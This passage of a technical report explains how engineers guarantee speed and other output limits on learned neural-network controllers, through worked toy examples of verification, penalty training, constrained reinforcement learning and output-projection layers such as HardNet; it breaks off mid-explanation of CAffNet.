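# Guaranteeing safety limits on the outputs of learned controllers: training, verification and repair

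## What an output limit is and what would guarantee it

A learned controller is a neural network that turns measurements into commands. In a car, the measurements might be the gap to the vehicle ahead and the speed the driver has set, and the command might be a target speed for the engine and brakes to follow. Such networks appeal to engineers when the desired behaviour is hard to write down as rules but easy to demonstrate or reward.

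Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) remark in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that safety requirements are often easy to state but hard to enforce. A speed cap, for example, requires only that the controller never command more than 15 metres per second. Enforcing it is difficult because the network computes each command using weights that nobody chose by hand. This report examines whether engineers can guarantee the cap by the way they train or build the network, and what checking and repairing the finished network add.

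### What a ReLU network computes

A feedforward neural network, a common kind, works in layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer i as z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i). The layer multiplies its input z_{i−1} by a weight matrix W_i, adds a vector of constants b_i (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, the activation, to each entry of the result. The first layer receives the measurements, and the last one produces the command, usually without an activation. A very common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

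ReLU is piecewise linear (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*), and so is a network built from ReLUs and weighted sums. The network's input space splits into pieces according to which units are on and which are at zero. Within each piece, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

A controller small enough to work through by hand has two inputs. The first, x1, is the gap ahead, scaled so that 0 means no gap and 1 the longest gap the sensor reports. The second, x2, is the requested speed on the same 0-to-1 scale. Two hidden units compute

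h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

and the commanded speed in metres per second is

v = c + a·h1 + b·h2.

The unit h2 switches on only when x1 exceeds x2, so the diagonal x1 = x2 divides the square of possible inputs into two pieces. The output is v = c + a(x1 + x2) where h2 is off, and v = c + (a + b)x1 + (a − b)x2 where it is on.

### How training sets the weights

Training starts from some weights, compares the network's outputs on sample inputs with the outputs wanted there, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, computes each adjustment from a few samples. In a real network it adjusts every weight, but to keep the arithmetic short, this example holds the two hidden units fixed and trains only a, b and c.

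Controller A has (a, b, c) = (4, 4, 6). In this example, a recorded drive supplies three samples: 6 m/s at (0, 0), 11 m/s at (0.5, 0.5) and 10.5 m/s at (0.5, 0). At the middle sample Controller A commands 10, which is 1 too low, so the squared error is 1. The slope of that error with respect to a is 2 × (10 − 11) × h1 = −2. The slope is also −2 with respect to c, and it is zero with respect to b because h2 is off there. A step of size 0.1 against the slope raises a to 4.2 and c to 6.2, which raises the command to 10.4. Repeating this over the three samples drives the total error towards zero. Only the setting (5, 4, 6), which we call Controller B, reaches zero.

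Controller B reproduces the recorded drive perfectly, and no command in the recording exceeds 11 m/s. But Controller B commands 16 m/s at (1, 1), a clear road with full speed requested, where the recording has no sample.

Many controllers instead learn by reinforcement learning, where a reward for good driving replaces the recorded commands. The same gap remains, because the procedure evaluates the network only at inputs that come up during training. Kresse and colleagues list the lack of formal guarantees among the main drawbacks of reinforcement learning.

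### Stating the limit

Write f for the function the network computes and v_max for the cap. The output limit is then the condition

for every x in the region X, f(x) ≤ v_max.

The set X is the input region, here the square where x1 and x2 both run from 0 to 1. Albarghouthi calls the part about inputs the precondition and the part about outputs the postcondition. He gives a speed limit for a robot working near people as an example of a safety property. A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but makes the postcondition false, such as (1, 1) for Controller B.

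The corners of the square settle the matter for both controllers.

| x1 (gap) | x2 (requested speed) | h1 | h2 | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 16 |

The diagonal cuts the square into two triangles, v is linear on each, and a linear function on a triangle takes its largest value at a corner. Controller A therefore never commands more than 14 anywhere in the square, including at untested points. This is a hard guarantee, meaning a proof that the limit holds for every input in the region, rather than a low measured rate of violations. Controller B's output equals the cap at (1, 0), which the limit allows, but exceeds it at (1, 1).

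Checking piece by piece works for two hidden units, but n units can have up to 2^n patterns of on and off. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the general problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This is why specialised programs called verifiers are used.

The guarantee also covers only inputs in X. If a miscalibrated sensor delivered (1.2, 1.2), Controller A would command 15.6. For the cap to hold on such inputs, an engineer has to prove it over a larger region or force the measurements back into the square before the network receives them.

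### Four kinds of limit

A constant cap on the command is the easiest limit to state, but it rules out very little. Controller A meets it and still commands 10 m/s at (0, 1), where there is no gap. Albarghouthi reports that a number of people in the verification community, himself included, think specification is harder than verification, and this toy example supports that view.

A cap can instead depend on the situation, as in f(x) ≤ v_max(x). For example, a cap of 5 + 10·x1 falls to 5 m/s when the gap closes. Controller A breaks that limit at (0, 0), where it commands 6 m/s. The oldest benchmark in the field, a network that advises an aircraft how to steer away from an intruder, has this conditional form. The engineers behind the collision avoidance software wrote nine properties for the network. In Cordeiro and colleagues' retelling, one of them forbids the network from advising "clear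 of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

Another kind of limit restricts how fast commands change, for example by requiring that two successive commands differ by no more than 0.5 m/s. Suppose the car ahead turns off and the gap reading jumps from 0.2 to 1 while x2 stays at 0.5. Controller A's command then jumps from 8.8 to 14 in a single step, which breaks this limit even though neither command is close to violating the cap. Because the condition involves two runs of the network, it fits poorly into the standard query language for verifiers. Cordeiro and colleagues criticise that language for needing special tooling whenever a property involves more than one run. One workaround is to give the network the previous command as an extra input, so that a single run contains both commands.

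The last limit is a cap on the vehicle's actual speed, which constrains the car, not the network's output. If the car is doing 20 m/s when Controller A takes over, it is over the speed cap from the start, even though it receives only commands of 14 or less. A steep descent could also push it over the cap. Any statement about actual speed needs a model of how the car responds to commands. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write such a model as x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k), where the next state depends on the present state, the command and random disturbance. (In their notation f is the vehicle, not the network.) They separate limits on the state from limits on the command and observe that engineers typically treat command limits as hard, while state limits may be soft. Control engineers call commands "inputs" because the vehicle receives them, so an "input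 constraint" in their papers is what this report calls an output limit.

### Four strengths of claim

The claim that a controller respects its cap can rest on very different evidence. Passing on a set of test samples is weak evidence, as Controller B shows. It violates its cap in two thin triangles that meet along the diagonal. One has corners (1, 0), (0.9, 0.9) and (1, 1) and an area of 0.05, and the other has corners (0.8, 1), (0.9, 0.9) and (1, 1) and an area of 0.01. Together they make up 6% of the square, so fifty independent, uniformly random tests would all miss them, and the controller would pass, with probability 0.94^50, or about 4.5%.

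Road data can easily do worse. The violating inputs all have a long gap and most have a high requested speed, so a log from city traffic would contain few of them. If one logged input in 200 fell in the two triangles, fifty draws from the log would miss them all with probability 0.995^50, about 78%. A tester who tried the corners would find the violation at once, but a network with hundreds of inputs has too many corners to try them all. A counterexample proves that the network can violate the limit, however it is found, but a failed search doesn't prove that the limit holds.

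Testing does support the next level of claim, that the limit holds with a stated probability. If violations filled 5.8% or more of the square, 50 tests drawn uniformly from it would all pass less than 5% of the time. After 50 tests without a violation, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that violations fill less than 5.8% of the square. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a violation. The stated probability is reliable only to the extent that the car meets inputs in the same proportions as the tests did.

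A probabilistic limit can apply to each time step or to the whole run. Brunke and colleagues define a probabilistic constraint as one that holds with at least probability p at each time step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a stricter version, in which the whole trajectory must remain in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. If each command obeys the cap with probability 0.999, and violations are independent, the probability that a run of 1,000 commands has no violations is only about 37%. At ten commands a second, that run is less than two minutes of driving. A limit on an average is weaker still, and Brunke and colleagues class such limits with the constraints that a method only encourages. Controller B would satisfy a limit that applied the cap to its average command, because its mean command over the square is about 11.7 m/s, well under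 the cap.

A hard guarantee is stronger than a probabilistic one because it is a proof for every input in the region. Two surveys, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and the one by Brunke and colleagues, both distinguish soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. For all but very small networks, the proof has to come from a verifier, which takes a fixed network and a property and reports whether the property holds, fails or could not be decided.

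A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. Liu and colleagues call it complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation where there is none. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines completeness more briefly, as recognising every true property as true. Soundness is essential for safety because an unsound verifier can pass a bad controller. If a verifier is sound but incomplete, the harm is limited to wasted effort on good controllers. For example, a quick method might take the largest value of each hidden unit in Controller A separately, 2 for h1 and 1 for h2, and get a ceiling of 6 + 8 + 4 = 18. The ceiling is correct, but no input reaches it. Without a tighter one, the method has to answer "unknown" even though the controller is within its cap.

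The field's annual competition penalizes wrong answers but not inconclusive ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, zero for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. The competing tools differ in the strength of their guarantees. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound, and as complete for ReLU networks given enough time. NNV has exact methods and a statistical one that can handle larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

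The strongest claim concerns the closed loop, the controller and the vehicle together, where each command changes the next measurement. The proof has to cover every state the car can reach from its allowed starting states, either over a stated period or indefinitely. Albarghouthi explains that this is harder because real physics and other road users are difficult to model precisely, and because the proof has to hold for arbitrarily many steps. Of the four claims, only this one can guarantee a limit on the car's actual speed.

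### What "by training alone" can mean

Ordinary optimisation can find weights that respect the limit. Controller A would respect its cap however someone had arrived at (4, 4, 6). But the argument about triangles and corners is what proves this, and nothing in the training record could replace it. Cordeiro and colleagues go a little further. They call robustness, the requirement that small changes of input cause only small changes of output, a property that networks "cannot learn from data alone", since it covers inputs outside the data set. Taken literally, that seems too strong, because a network may become robust by luck or by good design of the data, even though the data cannot show that it has.

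A network is also least likely to stay within a limit by luck when the best command lies exactly on it, as it often does in good control. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that an arbitrarily small error in imitating such a command can put the output over the limit. The paper proposes training the network towards a tighter limit. A network trained towards a cap of 14.5 stays within 15 if its error doesn't exceed 0.5 for any input. The paper leaves how to train a network to such worst-case accuracy outside its scope.

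Correcting the sampled commands doesn't guarantee a limit either. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) say that clipping commands during training is a useful heuristic but proves nothing about a continuum of states. They consider a hard limit on commands guaranteed only if the controller's last operation imposes it or a separate verification covers the operating region. They want results for controllers without a certificate labelled "simulation evidence".

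In a second reading, the training loss measures guaranteed bounds on the output over whole sets of inputs instead of errors at sample points. A low enough loss is then itself a proof. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) does this for systems with random disturbances. It divides the domain into cells, computes a bound for each, and trains a certificate, a second network whose inequalities show that the system reaches its goal and avoids danger. Once the loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid. The paper also trains from sampled scenarios, which gives a probabilistic certificate. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) also trains with bounds, because exact verification can be difficult to scale to deeper networks and larger state spaces. If the loss stalls above zero, the engineer has a trained network but no proof. Controller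 A's ceiling of 18 shows how a loose bound can cause this even when the weights already meet the limit.

The third possibility is to build the network so that its output stays within the limit whatever its weights are. The crudest way is to clip the output by replacing v with min(v, 15), which turns Controller B's 16 into 15. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) compares a built-in limit with penalising violations in training and then verifying the result. It chooses the built-in limit because verifying the command limits would have added a heavy computing burden, and the penalty would have diverted the optimisation from its main task of keeping the system stable. *ShardNet* (2026) draws on a more general method, a final layer that projects the output into a permitted set and so keeps it there during and after training.

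Whether this still counts as training alone is partly a matter of definition. Training determines how the car drives, but the guarantee comes from the clip, the last operation, which would hold even with random weights. The clip guarantees only what a formula on the command can express, so the car that entered at 20 m/s is still travelling at that speed when the first clipped command arrives.

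## Training with penalties for exceeding the limit

Clipping suits a fixed cap on a single command, but some rules have no obvious final operation that enforces them. An engineer may want a drone's controller to respond smoothly to its sensors, or want a collision-avoidance network to give any advice except "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close. Penalty training can take on such rules because it needs only a measure of how badly an output breaks them. The engineer adds that measure to the training loss:

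L = L_task + λ·L_limit.

Here L_task is the usual error against the recorded commands, L_limit grows as sampled outputs break the limit, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much violations count. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the sum.

### The penalty at a single input

Suppose the recorded command at one input is 16 m/s, the cap is 15, and training can move the command v freely. With a squared penalty, the loss above the cap is (v − 16)² + λ(v − 15)². Its slope is zero at

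v = 15 + 1/(1 + λ).

The command v is 15.5 for λ = 1 and 15.01 for λ = 99, and no finite λ brings it down to the cap of 15. This is because the slope of the squared penalty falls to zero as v approaches the cap, while the task error still has a slope there.

A linear penalty, λ·max(0, v − 15), has slope λ everywhere above the cap, however small the excess. The task error has a slope of magnitude 2 at v = 15, so the command that minimizes the total loss is exactly 15 when λ is 2 or more, and 16 − λ/2 when λ is smaller.

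Both results concern an input where training evaluates the penalty. No command in Controller B's recording exceeds the cap, so L_limit is zero on that recording. Penalty training on it would leave Controller B unchanged, however large λ was, and the violation at (1, 1) would remain.

The penalty needs no recorded command, so an engineer can apply it at inputs that nobody has driven. For example, suppose L_task is the sum of the three squared errors, and the engineer adds a linear penalty with λ = 2 at (0.9, 1), where Controller B commands 15.5. Minimising the total lowers that command to exactly 15, but the command at (1, 1) is still above the cap, at about 15.5. If the penalty applies at (1, 1) instead, the weights (a, b, c) become (4.4, 4.2, 6.2), and the commands at the four corners are 6.2, 10.6, 14.8 and 15. The corner check used for Controller A shows that this controller meets the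 cap everywhere in the square, but it has errors of 0.2 and 0.4 m/s on two of the recorded samples.

### Setting the weight

Nobody knows in advance how large λ must be for a real network, so engineers can try several values or let the training procedure adjust it. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) sets λ during training so that the penalty's gradient is half the size of the task's. This keeps either term from overwhelming the other, but it does not put the limit ahead of the task. In the one-point case, the two gradients point in opposite directions and the task's is always twice as large, so the command would move all the way to 16. The rule relies on a network having enough weights to reduce the penalty without losing much accuracy.

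### Turning a written rule into a loss

For a simple cap such as v ≤ 15, an obvious penalty is max(0, v − 15). Rules with "and", "or" and "if" have to be translated into a penalty. A differentiable logic does this by turning each part of the rule into a formula that gradient descent can use. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions of several such logics. In one of them, DL2, "a ≤ b" becomes max(a − b, 0), "and" becomes a sum, and "or" becomes a product.

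Consider the rule that the command must not exceed 5 m/s when the scaled gap is below 0.2. This is the same as requiring a gap of at least 0.2 or a command of at most 5, so DL2 turns it into

max(0.2 − x1, 0) · max(v − 5, 0).

For a gap of 0.1 and a command of 8, the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The penalty is zero when either part of the rule holds.

Fuzzy logics, an older family, grade truth from 0 to 1. In Gödel logic, "and" takes the smaller of two truth values, so the training signal comes only from the part that is doing worse. Affeldt and colleagues recount a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no version of "and" can simultaneously increase whenever either part increases, give the same result however the parts are grouped, and treat "x and x" as equal to x.

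Quantitative linear logic, the subject of Flinkow and colleagues' 2026 experiments, gives up the last of these properties. If a and b are the amounts by which two parts of a rule exceed their limits (negative when there is room to spare), it scores "a and b" as

(1/p)·log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)).

This formula is a smooth approximation of the maximum of a and b and is never below it, so a score of zero or less means that both parts hold. When both parts hold with 0.5 to spare, the score is −0.36 for p = 5 but +0.19 for p = 1, which still counts as a violation. In effect, both parts must hold with a safety margin, which is larger for smaller p.

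Researchers disagree about how much a low loss proves. DL2's loss is zero exactly when the rule holds. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is of little use because the loss never reaches exactly zero in practice. That seems too strong for a simple cap, since L_limit is exactly zero on the whole of Controller B's recording, although the recording covers only three inputs.

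### Searching for bad inputs

To cover more inputs, the training procedure can penalise the worst violation in the whole input region:

L = L_task + λ·max L_limit(f(x)), with the maximum over all x in X.

If the procedure could compute this maximum exactly, a zero penalty would prove that the controller stays within the limit throughout the region. In practice, it approximates the maximum by projected gradient descent. This method holds the weights fixed and starts from an input in the region. At each step, it computes how the penalty changes with each measurement, moves the input in the direction that increases the penalty, and returns any measurement that has left the region to the nearest edge. It repeats this for a number of steps, often from several random starts. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty at the worst input found.

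On Controller B, a search for the highest command could start at (0.2, 0.6), where the command is 10. The command rises at a rate of 5 in each measurement. A step of 0.1 times that slope leads to (0.7, 1.1), which the method moves back to (0.7, 1), where the command is 14.5. The next step ends at (1, 1), where the command is 16.

The same search fails if it climbs the penalty max(0, v − 15) instead of the command, because the penalty is flat at (0.2, 0.6) and the search never moves. Flinkow and colleagues suspect that this is one reason DL2 and the fuzzy logics did poorly in their experiments. Quantitative linear logic uses the signed difference v − 15, which still has a slope when the command is within the cap. But a signed term keeps lowering commands that already comply. In the one-point case with λ = 4, it would push the command down to 14.

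### A robot car whose robustness nobody could prove

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried penalty training followed by verification on a JetBot, a small camera-guided robot car. They built a track from Lego road plates at Maynooth University, took 385 images with the robot's camera, and marked the centre of the path in each. Their network, which has 234,136 trainable parameters, takes an image reduced to 112 × 112 grey pixels and returns the two coordinates of the path's centre. The robot calculates its motor commands from these coordinates.

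They wanted robustness rather than a speed cap. If no pixel changes by more than ε, neither output coordinate may change by more than δ. They trained one network on the images alone and another with a penalty for breaking this rule, using Gödel's logic to translate the rule into the penalty. They used projected gradient descent to search for the worst disturbance of each image, then calculated the penalty on the disturbed images and the task error on the originals. GradNorm adjusted λ during training as if it were another weight.

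The penalty appeared to work in testing. On the disturbed images, the second network, trained with the penalty, satisfied the rule much more often than the first and also located the path better.

The team had difficulty proving the rule. They found that α,β-CROWN, a verifier that has won the field's competition several times, would need modification to handle a network that outputs coordinates instead of classes. Of four other verifiers, one returned "unknown", two did not support operations in the network, and one stopped with an error. A sixth tool, NNV, returned guaranteed bounds on the output for one example image. When each pixel could change by 0.001, the ordinary network's point was bounded between 9 and 107 horizontally and between 19 and 97 vertically. The ranges for the penalty-trained network were slightly wider, at 8 to 107 and 15 to 97. At a pixel change of 0.01, the bounds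 for both networks covered the entire image, from 1 to 112 in both directions.

These bounds may be loose, like the ceiling of 18 for Controller A, and the real outputs may move far less, so the bounds do not show that the penalty failed. But they leave the robustness of both networks unproved, although the study aimed to obtain it by design. Bukhari and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the network's max-pooling and tanh layers, which many verifiers handle badly or not at all. An engineer who wants a proof therefore has to choose layers that the verifier can handle before training starts.

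### A glider with a conditional cap

A drone controller is closer to the speed example. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues trained a small network to steer a simulated glider along a sloping line by shifting its centre of mass. The network has six inputs (velocities, pitch and position) and one output between 0.181 and 0.193. One of the four rules caps the output at 0.187 when the glider is just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly.

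Compliance with each rule was measured on random inputs and on inputs chosen using projected gradient descent to break it. The ordinary network's root-mean-square error was 3.0% of the output range.

| Rule | Ordinary network: random / attacked inputs passing | Trained with DL2: random / attacked inputs passing | Typical error with DL2, as share of output range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: output at least 0.187 | 96.9% / 34.4% | 100% / 98.4% | 5.5% |
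| Near the line at a suitable pitch: output from 0.184 to 0.19 | 23.4% / 0% | 100% / 95.3% | 8.6% |
| Just above the line, fast, pitching down: output at most 0.187 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 95.3% | 10.2% |
| Near the line: output changes by at most 0.3 times the change in input | 57.8% / 0% | 100% / 71.9% | 15.4% |

The improvement is large, but the networks become less accurate. Under the conditional cap, the typical error more than tripled. For the smoothness rule in the last row, a fuzzy logic raised the pass rate under attack to 93.8%, but the error grew to 18% of the range, six times that of the ordinary network. Image classification showed a similar trade-off. On handwritten digits, DL2 raised the share of attacked images that passed a robustness test from 0.5% to 92.4% but lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 97.0%. With fuzzy logic, accuracy fell to 86.3%.

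The perfect scores on random inputs deserve some caution. Every percentage in the glider results is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each was measured on 64 test points. Passing all 64 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the average violation rate is below about 4.6%. The attacks found violations of all four rules after training, and Flinkow and colleagues themselves write that loss-based methods provide "(almost) no formal guarantees".

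The written rule can also contain errors. As printed, the conditional cap defines "moving fast" as a forward velocity of at most −0.3, but the listed range for that input starts at 0.97 m/s. This is presumably a misprint, since there were inputs to test in the experiment. But a verifier given the printed definition would have no inputs to check, so it would report that the rule holds.

### When penalties make proofs easier

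In their 2026 experiments on quantitative linear logic, Flinkow and colleagues also tried to prove that each trained network obeyed the rule. They trained small image classifiers five times per setting and gave the verifier Marabou up to 30 seconds per case. In one task, the network sorts pictures of clothes and shoes. It must score the correct class above every kind of footwear when the picture shows a garment, and above every kind of garment when it shows footwear, even after small changes to every pixel.

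| Training | Accuracy | Passing an attack with the training logic's own loss | Passing an attack with the new logic's loss | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | – | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| Quantitative linear logic, p = 5 | 85.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| Quantitative linear logic, p = 1 | 84.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 97.4% | 2.0% |

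The DL2 networks looked nearly perfect when tested only with DL2's own loss. But Marabou proved the rule in just 31.0% of cases and could not decide 36.6%, so it found counterexamples in the remaining 32.4%. The pass rate under attack depends on which attack is used, and an attack built from the same formula as the training can miss the same violations that the training missed.

The experiment is also good evidence that some penalty training makes later verification succeed more often. The new logic raised the proved share from 19.0% to 97.4% but lowered accuracy by three points. The larger safety margin at p = 1 may explain why that setting did better than p = 5, although the paper gives no bound relating the loss to the chance of a proof.

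Other tasks gave weaker results. On a stricter robustness rule for handwritten digits, training with the new logic led to 46.0% of cases being proved, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points between runs, while ordinary training and all the fuzzy logics stayed at zero. On a simpler robustness rule, the new logic tied with an older one, STL, at 93.4%. On a small set of dice photographs, ordinary training reached 6.2%, DL2 and the fuzzy logics did worse, and the new logic reached only 14.7%. The choice of penalty therefore matters a great deal, and a poor one may lead to fewer proved cases than training without a penalty. These networks are all classifiers, and Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative. Fewer violations should leave less for a later repair to change, but the study didn't test that.

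### Limits on expected cost

When a controller learns by reinforcement, there are no recorded commands to imitate, and the limit enters through a second signal alongside the reward. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form. Each step t has a cost c_t, for example 1 if the speed is over the limit and 0 if not. Training looks for the controller π that has the highest expected total reward J(π) subject to

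J_C(π) = E[Σ γ^t·c_t] ≤ d,

where E is the average over runs, γ is a discount that makes later steps count less, and d is the cost budget. The usual method solves

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d).

Training with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, adjusts the weight of the penalty automatically. It alternates between improving the controller for the current λ and updating λ, which rises while the constrained quantity is above its limit and falls while it is below.

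In the one-point case with a linear penalty, suppose λ starts at zero and grows after each round by half the command's excess over the cap. The successive commands are 16, 15.75, 15.56 and so on. λ approaches 2 and the command approaches the cap of 15, but every command along the way exceeds it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a controller may violate its constraints while the multiplier λ is still adapting, and that the method is no substitute for a hard safety filter. On a simulated car task, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measured a violation rate of 89.8% during training with the ordinary update of λ. A more elaborate update borrowed from control engineering reduced the rate to 50.2%.

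Even a fully trained controller that stays within its cost budget can exceed the safety limit on individual steps, because the budget applies to an average. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of seven such methods, includes tasks with a speed limit, where each step above the limit adds a cost of 1. A controller counts as safe if its average cost per episode, over 128 episodes, is below 25. It could therefore exceed the limit on 24 steps of every episode and still count as safe. So could a controller that exceeds the limit on 1,000 steps in one episode out of 50 and never in the others, since its average cost would be 20.

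The theory behind the method often also averages over controllers. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the classical guarantees apply to a controller chosen at random from all those that training produced. If the limited quantity totals 50 under half of these controllers and 0 under the rest, the random choice meets a limit of 25 on average, even though half of the controllers reach twice that. Engineers usually deploy the last controller, which the guarantees don't cover. Lu and colleagues add a squared penalty to the Lagrangian and prove, for simple classes of controller, that the last one also comes close to meeting the limit, though still only in its expected total.

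If costs are never negative, meeting a budget of zero for their expected total means that violations have probability zero in the situations that training covers. But a zero budget can be impossible to meet. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one for room temperature. Some episodes began with the room already outside the comfort range, so no controller could have an expected violation of zero. The multiplier rose to its ceiling of 100 in all ten runs, and violations remained. A positive budget would have let the multiplier settle but, as the paper points out, would have replaced a requirement on every step with a limit on the total. A zero budget for exceeding a cap on commands can be met, because a controller can always choose a lower command. Training still has to estimate the expected cost from sampled runs, though, and a rare violation may appear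 in none of them.

Many trained controllers exceed the limit even on average. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested three established methods on simulated racing tasks with a cost limit of 25. All three stayed within the limit at the easiest level, but every run exceeded it at the next level, with mean costs from 45.1 to 133.0. Training lasted only a million steps and no controller completed a stage of the route, so the results are weak evidence of which method is safest.

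*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a multiplier with a hard override in controllers that learn how long to wait between commands. With the multiplier and a violation budget of 1%, the best saved version of a pendulum controller had a hard violation rate of 7.95%, and the final version averaged 43.5%, with wide differences between training runs. For a quadrotor, the best and final versions had rates of 35.4% and 59.4%. The override replaced the learned action whenever a check predicted a violation, so its rate was zero by construction. It also sent commands less often than the multiplier method on the pendulum, quadrotor and cart-pole tasks.

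## Building the limit into the controller's output

The override in *Learning When to Act* changed the command after the network had computed it. For a fixed speed cap, such an override takes a single operation. If z is the network's raw output, the car receives

v = min(z, 15).

This clip works for any weights, so the cap holds before, during and after training, and there is no need to confirm it with a verifier. It also holds outside the input region, where the miscalibrated reading (1.2, 1.2) now produces 15.

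A smooth alternative squashes the raw output into the permitted range:

v = 7.5 + 7.5·tanh(z).

Tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the command stays between 0 and 15. But the curve flattens towards both ends. To command 14.9, the network needs a raw output z of about 2.5, where a small change in z has less than 3% of the effect it has in the middle of the range.

### A cap that shrinks with the gap

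A fixed cap still lets Controller A command 10 m/s when there is no gap at all. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from speed v stops within v²/(2·5) metres. To be able to stop within a gap of d metres, it must therefore obey

v ≤ min(15, √(2·5·d)).

This allows 10 m/s at a gap of 10 m. The square root reaches 15 m/s at 22.5 m, and beyond that only the fixed cap applies. The output layer becomes v = min(z, 15, √(10d)), which is as easy to compute as the plain clip. If the longest gap the sensor can measure is 50 m, the input (0.2, 1) means a gap of 10 m, and Controller A's raw command of 10.8 m/s becomes 10 m/s. At (0, 1), where the gap is 0, its raw command of 10 m/s becomes 0.

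The layer guarantees that the commanded speed satisfies this formula, but the formula may be wrong for the road. It assumes that the obstacle stands still, the brakes respond at once, and the car is travelling at the commanded speed. With a half-second delay before braking, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 15 m to stop, and the safe speed at a 10 m gap drops to about 7.8 m/s. The gap reading also has to be right. If the sensor reports 12 m when the gap is 10 m, the layer allows 10.95 m/s, and the car is still moving at about 4.5 m/s when it reaches the obstacle.

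### Several limits at once

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, use a form of the clip that also works for controllers with several outputs. For a raw output vector z and one limit aᵀy ≤ b, where a and b may depend on the input, the nearest permitted output is

y = z − (a/‖a‖²)·ReLU(aᵀz − b).

With one output and a = 1, this is min(z, b), so it covers both speed caps. For several limits, their layer computes

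y = z + A⁺[ReLU(b_l − Az) − ReLU(Az − b_u)].

Each row of A holds the coefficients of one limit, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper bounds, and A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of A.

Suppose a controller outputs a speed v and a steering angle s in degrees, positive to the right. The limits are v ≤ 15 and v + s ≤ 18, so a fast car must not steer sharply right. The raw output (14, 8) breaks only the second limit. HardNet's layer returns (14, 4), because it leaves the speed unchanged when it is already within its limit and corrects only the steering angle. The nearest permitted output is (12, 6). Finding that point generally requires an iterative search, whereas HardNet computes its output directly from a formula.

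The formula requires that every input has at least one permitted output and that no row of A is a linear combination of the others. The second condition means that A cannot have more rows than the controller has outputs. Min and Azizan prove that the output always obeys the limits when both conditions hold.

The speed-cap layer never moves the output further from a wanted command that obeys the cap. If that command is at most 15, then min(z, 15) is at least as close to it as z was. HardNet's universal approximation theorem extends this to several limits. If plain networks can approximate every function in some class as closely as desired, then the same networks with the layer can do so for every function in the class that obeys the limits. The theorem assumes a bounded, closed input region and a matrix A that varies continuously with the input. It doesn't guarantee that training will find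 the good weights it proves exist.

In one experiment, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 samples from the middle of a range and tested them over the whole range, with a known upper or lower limit on the output in each part. HardNet had a mean squared error of 0.16 and no violations. The error was 1.85 for an ordinary network and 2.36 for one trained with a penalty. HardNet did better because the limits carried information about the parts of the range without samples. When samples covered the whole range, its error was 0.06, slightly above the 0.04 to 0.05 of the other methods. On an optimisation problem with 100 variables and 100 limits, HardNet came within about 1% of a conventional solver's result and took 6.7 milliseconds on the test set, compared with the solver's 1,182.

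### More limits than outputs

Steering left needs a matching limit, v − s ≤ 18. There are now three limits on two outputs, so HardNet's condition fails and AAᵀ has no inverse. The formula can use a more general pseudoinverse instead, but it then turns (14, 8) into about (12.7, 6), which still breaks v + s ≤ 18.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove the condition. Their layer leaves z alone if it obeys every limit. Otherwise it goes through every combination of limits up to the number of outputs, and for each combination γ it computes a point that meets those limits exactly:

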